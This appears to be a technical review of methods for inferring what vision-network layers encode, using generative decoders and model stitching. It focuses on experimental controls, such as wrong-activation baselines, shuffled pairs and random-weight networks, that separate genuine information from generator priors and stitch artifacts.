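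Photographs with unusual backgrounds are a better test of whether the layer encodes the background. If the layer ignored the background, a sample would still match a savanna photograph with probability 0.95, but a snow photograph with probability only 0.05. If the layer fully encoded the background, a sample would match either photograph with probability 1. A match therefore raises the odds that the layer encodes the background by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for savanna, and by a factor of 20 for snow.

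Pasting a leopard into a new scene can leave hard edges and mismatched lighting, which may affect the activation. Pasting the same leopard into a different savanna photograph would be a sensible control. Comparing the activations directly would also help. If they differ a lot while the generated samples stay the same, the stitch or the generator may be failing to show the difference.

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a test of this kind on brightness. The HOG descriptor summarises the directions of edges and is normalised so that it shouldn't contain absolute brightness, yet their decoder still made dark regions dark. They suspected that a small constant in the normalisation might let some brightness through, so they multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the brightness in it evidently came from other cues, such as the pattern of edges and the content of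 the scene. In their tinted apple test on AlexNet, by contrast, the reconstruction took on each new tint.

Bordes and colleagues used the same design in their experiments with altered scale and colour. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments on pictures unlike those in ImageNet, so the result doesn't seem to depend on familiar subjects.

One can also keep the activation fixed and change the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, inverts its features in three ways: by searching over pixels with no image prior, by training a randomly initialised network whose architecture acts as the prior, and by guiding a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. A property that appears only with the diffusion model is more likely to come from the prior. But a weak prior can hide what the features contain. When Bordes and colleagues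 compared their diffusion model with the untrained-network method, the untrained network's pictures were so poor that it was hard to tell whether a label-trained network ignored the background.

### Decoding the wrong activation

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity often use a similar pipeline, training a map from the recordings into a frozen generator. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested a published method that generated five pictures per recording and presented the one closest to the original. Choosing the best of five still gave convincing results after they shuffled the recordings to remove information about which image the person had seen.

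In the leopard example, a single sample has a 5% chance of showing snow, but the chance that at least one of five samples does is 23%. Anyone who then presents the snowy picture has used the original image to choose it.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a control that would also suit stitches. They run the trained pipeline on the wrong recording and compute

Λ = score with the right recording − score with the wrong one,

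where both scores compare the picture with the same target. The choice of the wrong recording matters. Suppose that a reconstruction of a leopard scores 0.80, a picture decoded from another leopard's activation scores 0.75 against the same photograph, and one decoded from a teapot's activation scores 0.30. Then Λ is 0.50 with the teapot and only 0.05 with the other leopard, so most of the apparent success comes from getting the kind of animal right. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated the measure on independent data, and a positive value doesn't show that every visible detail is genuine.

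They also show how far the category alone can go. In a common test, a reconstruction has to be closer to its original than to one other randomly chosen image. If a method always gets the category right and otherwise guesses, its accuracy with k equally common categories is

1 − 1/(2k),

which is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be 99.95%.

Bordes and colleagues' ranking test is much harder to pass this way. With 50 validation images per class, if a picture conveyed only the class, its original would rank about 25th on average. RCDM's mean ranks were all between 1 and 6, so its pictures must convey more than the class, at least as the source network represents it.

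### Label matches in FeatInv

Neukirch and colleagues call the classifier's output the most reliable measure of reconstruction quality. The table shows how often the network gave a reconstruction the same top label as the original photograph. For the baseline in the last column, they gave FeatInv's generator, MiniSD, only the name of a class and its broader category, and checked how often the classifier recognised the result.

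| Source network | Reconstruction, full map | Reconstruction, pooled vector | Image from class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

A generator that receives nothing but a class name gets 68% to 72%, so matches of 63% to 81% are not strong evidence that the reconstructions preserve anything beyond the class. If the network also accepts any of its top five labels, the results are even closer, at 87%, 94% and 95% for the full maps and 89%, 92% and 93% for the class names. (The reconstructions didn't get the class from their prompt, which was the same general request for a high-quality image each time.)

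The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, though. Neukirch and colleagues score the baseline against the class in the prompt, but score the reconstructions against the network's own label for the photograph, even if that label is wrong. Photographs can also be ambiguous. If ResNet50 barely prefers "leopard" to "jaguar" for a half-hidden animal, even a very good reconstruction may change the label, whereas an image generated from a class name probably shows the animal clearly. On the other hand, MiniSD may draw some rare breeds badly, which would lower the baseline.

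So we can't conclude from ResNet50's 63% that its reconstructions convey less than a class name, or from SwinV2's 81% that its reconstructions convey more. A fairer baseline would be to generate an image from the class name that the network gave each photograph, then check whether the network gives the generated image the same label.

Another limit of label matching is that a low match rate doesn't mean the layer lacks information about the label. In each of these networks, the pooled vector completely determines the label. A stitch that read off the label and passed its name to MiniSD might match about 70% of the time, but the actual stitches matched 18% to 23% of the time.

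A preserved label also doesn't mean that the details are right. Perera and colleagues heavily compressed ConvNeXt's features, and the accuracy of predictions made from them fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 86.4%. But when they retrained their inversion method on the compressed features, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between its pictures and the originals roughly doubled, from 0.171 to 0.353. The compressed features still held nearly everything the classifier needed, but the generator had to supply much more of the picture.

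### Reconstructions judged by other networks

Neukirch and colleagues also had each network label the reconstructions made from the other networks' features:

| Features from | Labelled by ResNet50 | Labelled by ConvNeXt | Labelled by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

They take this as evidence of robustness, and it does suggest that the match doesn't depend on quirks of ResNet50. Pictures made from ResNet50's features keep SwinV2's label slightly more often than ResNet50's own. But all three networks also recognise most images generated from a class name, so their agreement can't show that the pictures preserve more than the class.

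SwinV2 is the only network that does best at label matching on pictures made from its own features. We would expect this of every network if label matching measured how well a picture conveys one particular network's representation.

The sources rank in the same order for all three networks, with SwinV2 first and ResNet50 last. The simplest explanation is that SwinV2's features produce better copies of the photograph, perhaps because of their finer grid, and that any network gives a good copy the same label as the original. ResNet50's 77% for pictures from SwinV2's features would then reflect the quality of the copies, and wouldn't mean that SwinV2's features contain more information about ResNet50's decisions than ResNet50's own features do.

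### Things the generator cannot draw

A generator can also hide what a layer encodes. If the generator has never learned to draw a leopard in snow, p(x) is practically zero for all such images. The samples will show savanna or something odd, even if the activation clearly encodes snow. In an extreme case, the StyleGAN2 had learned only animal faces but had to decode photographs of all kinds of objects.

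Bordes and colleagues gave a self-supervised network colour-coded maps of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, in which each colour marks a type of object. They used RCDM, their diffusion model for decoding a single representation, to reconstruct the maps. An RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs reconstructed them badly. When they trained another RCDM on Cityscapes maps, without changing the source network, the reconstructions almost matched the originals. The representation therefore already contained the information that the first RCDM had failed to reconstruct.

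Shirakawa and colleagues describe a recovery check that takes less compute than training a new generator for every doubtful case. They give the generator the correct latent features of the original image instead of features predicted from the recordings. If the generator doesn't reproduce the image, even a perfect map from the recordings couldn't have recovered it. Two methods built on text-to-image models returned pictures with the right kind of content, but they looked quite different from the originals. An older method, which optimises an image to match the features of a recognition network, returned close copies.

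For a latent diffusion model, the simplest recovery check is to run the photograph through the autoencoder alone. If the autoencoder loses a detail, that detail's absence from the generated images isn't evidence that the source network lost it. A good copy is weaker evidence that the full generator can reproduce the photograph, because the check skips the denoiser, which may still rarely produce the right latent code.

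### Tests on unfamiliar images

FeatInv and RCDM were mostly tested on ImageNet validation photographs, which show the same 1,000 classes as the training photographs. A method can do well on familiar subjects by filling gaps with typical content. Shirakawa and colleagues found this problem in the brain decoding methods they studied. The standard image collection fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes and tennis, and the test images closely resembled the training images. On a collection designed to avoid this overlap, the text-guided methods did much worse. They turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else.

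RCDM did better on unfamiliar material, at least in the examples that Bordes and colleagues show. They tried microscope images of cells, a statue, sketches, cartoons and a photograph of the Earth, and the samples shared visible features with the originals. They also searched the training set for each sample's nearest neighbours, and the results suggested that RCDM wasn't copying stored photographs. A match on unfamiliar material is stronger evidence about the representation than a match on a typical dog, because the generator's prior is unlikely to produce the right features by itself.

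A mismatch on unfamiliar material is harder to interpret. In Neukirch and colleagues' test on artworks, the reconstructions from ConvNeXt's features kept the content but often changed the style. Stable Diffusion can draw in many styles, so the frozen generator is probably not the main obstacle. It would help to train a second ControlNet on artworks while leaving ConvNeXt unchanged, as in the Cityscapes experiment. If reconstructions of held-out artworks then showed the correct styles, ConvNeXt must have encoded at least some of what distinguishes those styles, unless a typical style was being guessed from the subject. Ruling that out would require pictures of the same scene in different styles.

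## When a stitch works for the wrong reason

Like the generator, the stitch can mislead. It is trained to produce a good final result, and it can sometimes do so without translating one network's representation into the other's. Researchers have studied this mostly by stitching together classifiers, whose accuracy is easy to measure. Bansal and colleagues took high accuracy after stitching as evidence that two networks encode images similarly, but several later experiments reached high accuracy with representations that can hardly be similar.

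### Late layers that fit into early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each network had four stages of one or two blocks, giving 2⁴ = 16 designs, and all reached over 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, the researchers stitched every block of the first, the sender, to every block of the second, the receiver. Each stitch was a convolution, applied after copying values into a larger grid where necessary.

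They expected each layer to fit its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Instead, accuracy was high, often near 90%, whenever the sending layer lay proportionally at least as late as the receiving one:

i/I ≥ j/J,

where i is the layer's position in a sender of length I, and j is the position in a receiver of length J. Layer 6 of 8 would fit into layer 1 of 4, for example, but layer 1 of 8 would not fit into layer 3 of 4. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 showed the same pattern in both directions.

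The condition can also be written as i/I + (1 − j/J) ≥ 1, which means the stitched network works if it contains at least one full network's worth of layers. In the first example the total is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Accuracy seems to depend much more on whether enough processing takes place than on whether the two layers do the same job.

As a control, Hernandez and colleagues replaced the sender or the receiver with an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy was low for all but a few combinations at the corners of the grid of results, so the stitches weren't powerful enough to learn the whole task. When a random sender has processed the image through only a layer or so, the stitch can undo this and give an early layer of the trained receiver usable input. Similarly, the stitch can compensate for a random receiver that has only a few layers left to run.

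Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for the main result. The first is that the usual account of what layers keep and discard either makes the result unsurprising or is wrong. If late layers still hold most of the image's detail, a stitch can recover what an early layer needs. If they hold little besides the class, the stitch only has to pass on the class. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch produces activations that are unlike any the receiver normally computes but still lead to the right label.

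To test the hacking hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitches to copy the receiver's own activations. If the ordinary stitches were hacking the receiver, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the copying stitches' outputs were. The mean squared error was about 1,000 times larger in one of four groups of results, but only 1.7 to 2.8 times larger in the other three. The paper doesn't label the groups, so it is hard to tell why one differs so much. They call the test inconclusive. The copying stitches also gave low accuracy, even after 30 passes through the training data, compared with 4 for the ordinary ones.

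In an appendix, they stitched intermediate layers into the receiver's first layer, so that the stitch's output was an image. They hoped the images would reveal any hacking, but found only that detail faded as the sending layer got deeper. This doesn't rule out hacking, because a pattern too faint for people to notice can change a classifier's label.

### Matching clusters instead of content

A deep classifier layer tends to group images by class, and a linear map can often convert one network's groups into another's. Suppose the sender's average activation is (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and the receiver outputs "cat" for (5, 2) and "dog" for (−1, 3). The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (−1, 3) maps the sender's averages exactly to those two points. It would work just as well if the sender's two groups were trucks and violins, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the numbers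 represent.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this without a sender. They generated a cluster of random vectors for each class and trained a stitch from these clusters into an ImageNet classifier. The random vectors gave 96.59% accuracy when stitched in before the third block and 100% deeper in the network, compared with the classifier's own 76.13% on photographs. When stitched in before the first block, the vectors gave only 4.77%. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy fell as Smith and colleagues spread the clusters out, which supports their view that clustering explains most of the success.

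They also stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 0 counted as a 1. The stitched network learned the shifted labels well, especially in the later layers. If the stitch had translated the representation faithfully, the network would still have classified each 0 as a 0.

### Task loss and direct matching

The way a stitch is fitted affects how freely it can depart from the receiver's normal activations. Let z_A and z_B be the activations of the sender and the receiver for the same image, Ψ_B the rest of the receiver, and y the correct label. Task loss matching minimises the average of

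loss(Ψ_B(S(z_A)), y),

while direct matching minimises the average of

‖S(z_A) − z_B‖.

The first measures only the final answer, while the second compares the stitch's output with the activation the receiver would have computed itself.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs), all trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They stitched each layer to every layer of the same network to check whether it matched itself best, then repeated this between networks with different starting weights, where each layer should best match its counterpart. The table shows how often the best match, judged by the stitched network's accuracy, was the expected layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets' eight blocks and 8.3% for the ViTs' twelve.

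| Fitting method | Same ResNet | Same ViT | Different ResNets | Different ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |

The task-loss stitches started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the within-network test perfectly, so training on labels must have caused the failures. Some of these may be near-ties, since tiny differences decide the best match when many stitches give almost full accuracy. But a measure that scores distant layers almost equally is of little use for comparing representations.

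To check what the task-loss stitches produced, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its natural activations from unusual ones. The detectors could often separate the stitched activations from the natural ones completely. Direct matching, by contrast, gave natural-looking activations wherever it gave high accuracy. These results are much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than the earlier error test. Distant layers could also still be stitched in a ResNet whose grids were all the same size, so resizing doesn't explain why they can be stitched. The detector experiments covered only small networks and CIFAR-10.

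Direct matching has a weakness too, because a small error at the stitch can grow in later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in larger networks, stitching DINOv2 to SigLIP2, a vision transformer trained on images and text. The error was only about 0.001 at the stitch but much larger in the receiver's final features, particularly when the stitch was at an early layer. If each of 22 remaining layers increased the error by half, 0.001 would grow to about 7.5.

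Task loss did even worse at early layers. With the stitch after layer 2 of 24, training with task loss scored 25.1% on satellite image classification, compared with 49.4% for direct matching. Mai and colleagues got 51.4% by training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features instead. So a failed stitch may only mean that the training method was unsuitable.

### Images with the same activation

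Even direct matching can make two networks look alike when they rely on different features of the image. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) attribute this to testing only "forward compatibility", which is whether the receiver can use the sender's activations. They also test "backward compatibility", which is whether images that have the same representation in the sender also have the same representation in the receiver.

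For each training photograph x, a 200-step pixel search looks for an image x′ that produces almost the same activation in the sender. The stitch is then trained on the x′ images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and tested on ordinary photographs. If the receiver also responds similarly to x and x′, the stitch learns the same map it would learn from the original photographs. Otherwise it learns the wrong targets and fails the test.

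One of the senders used by Athanasiadis and colleagues had learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs by coloured pixels added to give away the class, and it did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. Under standard stitching, its deep layers still appeared highly similar to those of a normal classifier, whichever loss the researchers used. With the x′ images, the similarity quickly dropped to chance level, except when the targets were the correct labels, which don't depend on the receiver.

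In another experiment, the coloured pixels appeared in the stitch's training images but not in those of either network. The standard stitches still learned to use the pixels, but training on the x′ images largely prevented this. A stitch can therefore use information that passes through the sender even though neither network has learned to use it.

The new method may sometimes be too strict. Images found by searching from noise are often unlike photographs, so two networks could respond differently to them and still respond similarly to real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their results against.

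### Stitches that replace missing layers

Hernandez and colleagues could not join an early layer to a late one with their convolutions. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, did so with more flexible stitches, which resize the grid by interpolation and apply non-linear transformations. Some versions have a narrow middle section to save computation. A network stitched this way from the low layers of a ResNet-50 and the high layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, came close to the original models' ImageNet accuracy.

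This join skips layers that would normally do much of the processing that turns edges and textures into objects, so the stitch has presumably learned to do it instead. The high accuracy is useful for building new networks, but it doesn't show that a low ResNet layer resembles a high Swin layer.

Extra flexibility also made the most difference at an early layer in Mai and colleagues' experiments. When they stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2, a linear stitch gave 26.1% and a small non-linear network gave 51.7%. After layer 22, the figures were 69.6% and 71.8%. As a control, they inserted the same non-linear stitch into each network on its own after layer 22, which gave 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2. Joining the two networks therefore added only about two percentage points to the better control result.

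Bansal and colleagues warned about the extreme case of training all the upper layers as well, and showed that the accuracy can then fail to distinguish a trained lower network from a random one.

### What carries over to generators

A generator outputs a picture, so there is no label to compare it with. The closest equivalent of task loss is Herdt and colleagues' loss, which compares the source network's activation for the reconstruction with the original activation. Both losses depend only on the output of a frozen network after the stitch, so the stitch's own output can be anything. If an unnatural input to StyleGAN2 produces a picture with the right ResNet50 activation, training will reward it, even if the picture matches only through a quirk of ResNet50.

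Herdt and colleagues' stitch is less likely than a pixel search to exploit such quirks, though it still could. The search can set 150,528 values separately for each image, while the Layer3 stitch has 524,288 weights for all 4,738 training images, or about 111 per image. The stitch can also produce only images that StyleGAN2 can generate.

Balogh and Jelasity's detector could help, because a GAN can supply any number of natural activations for comparison. It should compare the vectors at single positions, since Herdt and colleagues enlarge the grid by copying, and the detector could otherwise identify every stitched activation by the resulting blocks. Even then, an unusual vector wouldn't prove that the stitch exploits a quirk, because a GAN trained on animals may need unusual activations to draw a teapot.

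Wehrheim and colleagues' regression is a form of direct matching. It is trained to predict the latent code that produced the image, so fooling the source network does not reduce its training error. But when several codes fit one activation, it returns their average. Mai and colleagues' result also suggests why a nearly correct code can still give the wrong picture, since a small error may grow as it passes through the generator.

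Rombach and colleagues' invertible stitch and the ControlNet in FeatInv don't produce an average, and their training doesn't reward them for fooling the source network. But both are large enough to learn much of the decoding themselves, as Traft's stitches probably learned to do the work of the missing layers. Pictures made with either one are evidence about the activation only where their details match those of new photographs.

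An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows why that condition matters. They stitched the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the decoder of one trained on handwritten digits. In one version they paired the classes arbitrarily, for example bags with 0 and coats with 1. The stitched autoencoder turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits. The encoder had never processed a digit, so the shape of the digit came entirely from the stitch and the decoder. The encoder only had to supply some way of telling a bag from a coat.

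### Controls for a stitched generator

These experiments suggest several controls. Each one compares the result with what we would expect if the stitch worked for some other reason:

| Control | Expected if the picture follows the activation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decode another image's activation | Similarity to the original drops sharply | Similarity barely changes |
| Retrain the stitch on shuffled pairs | New photographs come out much worse | They come out about as well |
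| Compare the pictures in a test network | Similarity stays high | Similarity is high only in the source network |
| Try stitches of increasing size | A small stitch already does well | Only large stitches do well |
| Use a source network with random weights | The trained network does better, at least with small stitches | Both do equally well at every size |

Shuffling the training pairs is most informative when done both across the whole dataset and only within classes. Suppose the latent codes have a variance of 10, with 6 from differences between classes and 4 from differences within them. A regression trained on completely shuffled pairs can only learn the overall average code, so its squared error on new images would be about 10. With shuffling only within classes, the regression can still learn each class's average code, and its error would be about 4. The real stitch therefore has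 to get well below 4 to show that it passes on anything about the individual photograph.

The shuffled stitches need to be tested on new images, because a large stitch could memorise the wrong pairs. If a stitch draws samples, the comparison should use likelihoods or many samples per image, because a single random sample can have a larger error than the average even when the stitch is correct.

A test network must differ enough from the source network, as Herdt and colleagues' results for ResNet34 and VGG19 showed. Even then, the two networks can agree when the generator has filled gaps with typical content.

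If only large stitches do well, that is a warning sign, but the layer may still hold the information in a form that takes a lot of computation to extract. A larger stitch can also do worse than a smaller one. Mai and colleagues' most flexible stitch, an adapted copy of one of the sender's layers, scored below the small non-linear network in 10 of 12 comparisons. Size alone is a poor guide to what a stitch will learn, and each version needs its own training settings.

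### Good pictures from a random network

In the last control, even an untrained network may produce good reconstructions. Herdt and colleagues used their pixel search to try to recover a photograph from the Layer2 features of untrained ResNet34s, in order to study the noise caused by stride-2 convolutions.

This is possible because random calculations don't necessarily destroy information. Suppose that a layer with arbitrary weights computes

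y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = 3x₁ − x₂.

If a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, the input (1, 2) gives the output (5, 1). Anyone who knows the weights can recover the input, since x₁ = (y₁ + 2y₂)/7 = 1 and x₂ = (3y₁ − y₂)/7 = 2. ReLU sets negative values to 0, but a second filter with the opposite weights would preserve them. If the first filter gives −3, the second gives 3. A layer with many random filters will often contain enough near-opposites to preserve most of the input. ResNet50's Layer1, for example, outputs 802,816 numbers for an image of 150,528 numbers.

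A stitch can learn to reverse a random network's calculation, at least near the input, as in the corner cases of Hernandez and colleagues' control. If the generator has learned to draw leopards, the result may be a leopard with eyes and spots in the right places, even though the random network has no learned feature for either. The network has only passed on enough of the image for the stitch and the generator to reconstruct them. A leopard decoded from a trained network could arise in the same way, so the picture alone doesn't show that the network has learned a feature for eyes.

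A poor picture from a random network is less conclusive, because the information may be there in a form that the stitch can't decode, especially in a deep layer. If a small stitch works for the trained network but only a large one works for the random network, training has probably made the information easier to extract. Training may also have removed information, in which case a large stitch could produce more accurate pictures from the random network than from the trained one.

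Changes during training, as in Rombach and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, are better evidence of learned features than the quality of any one picture.
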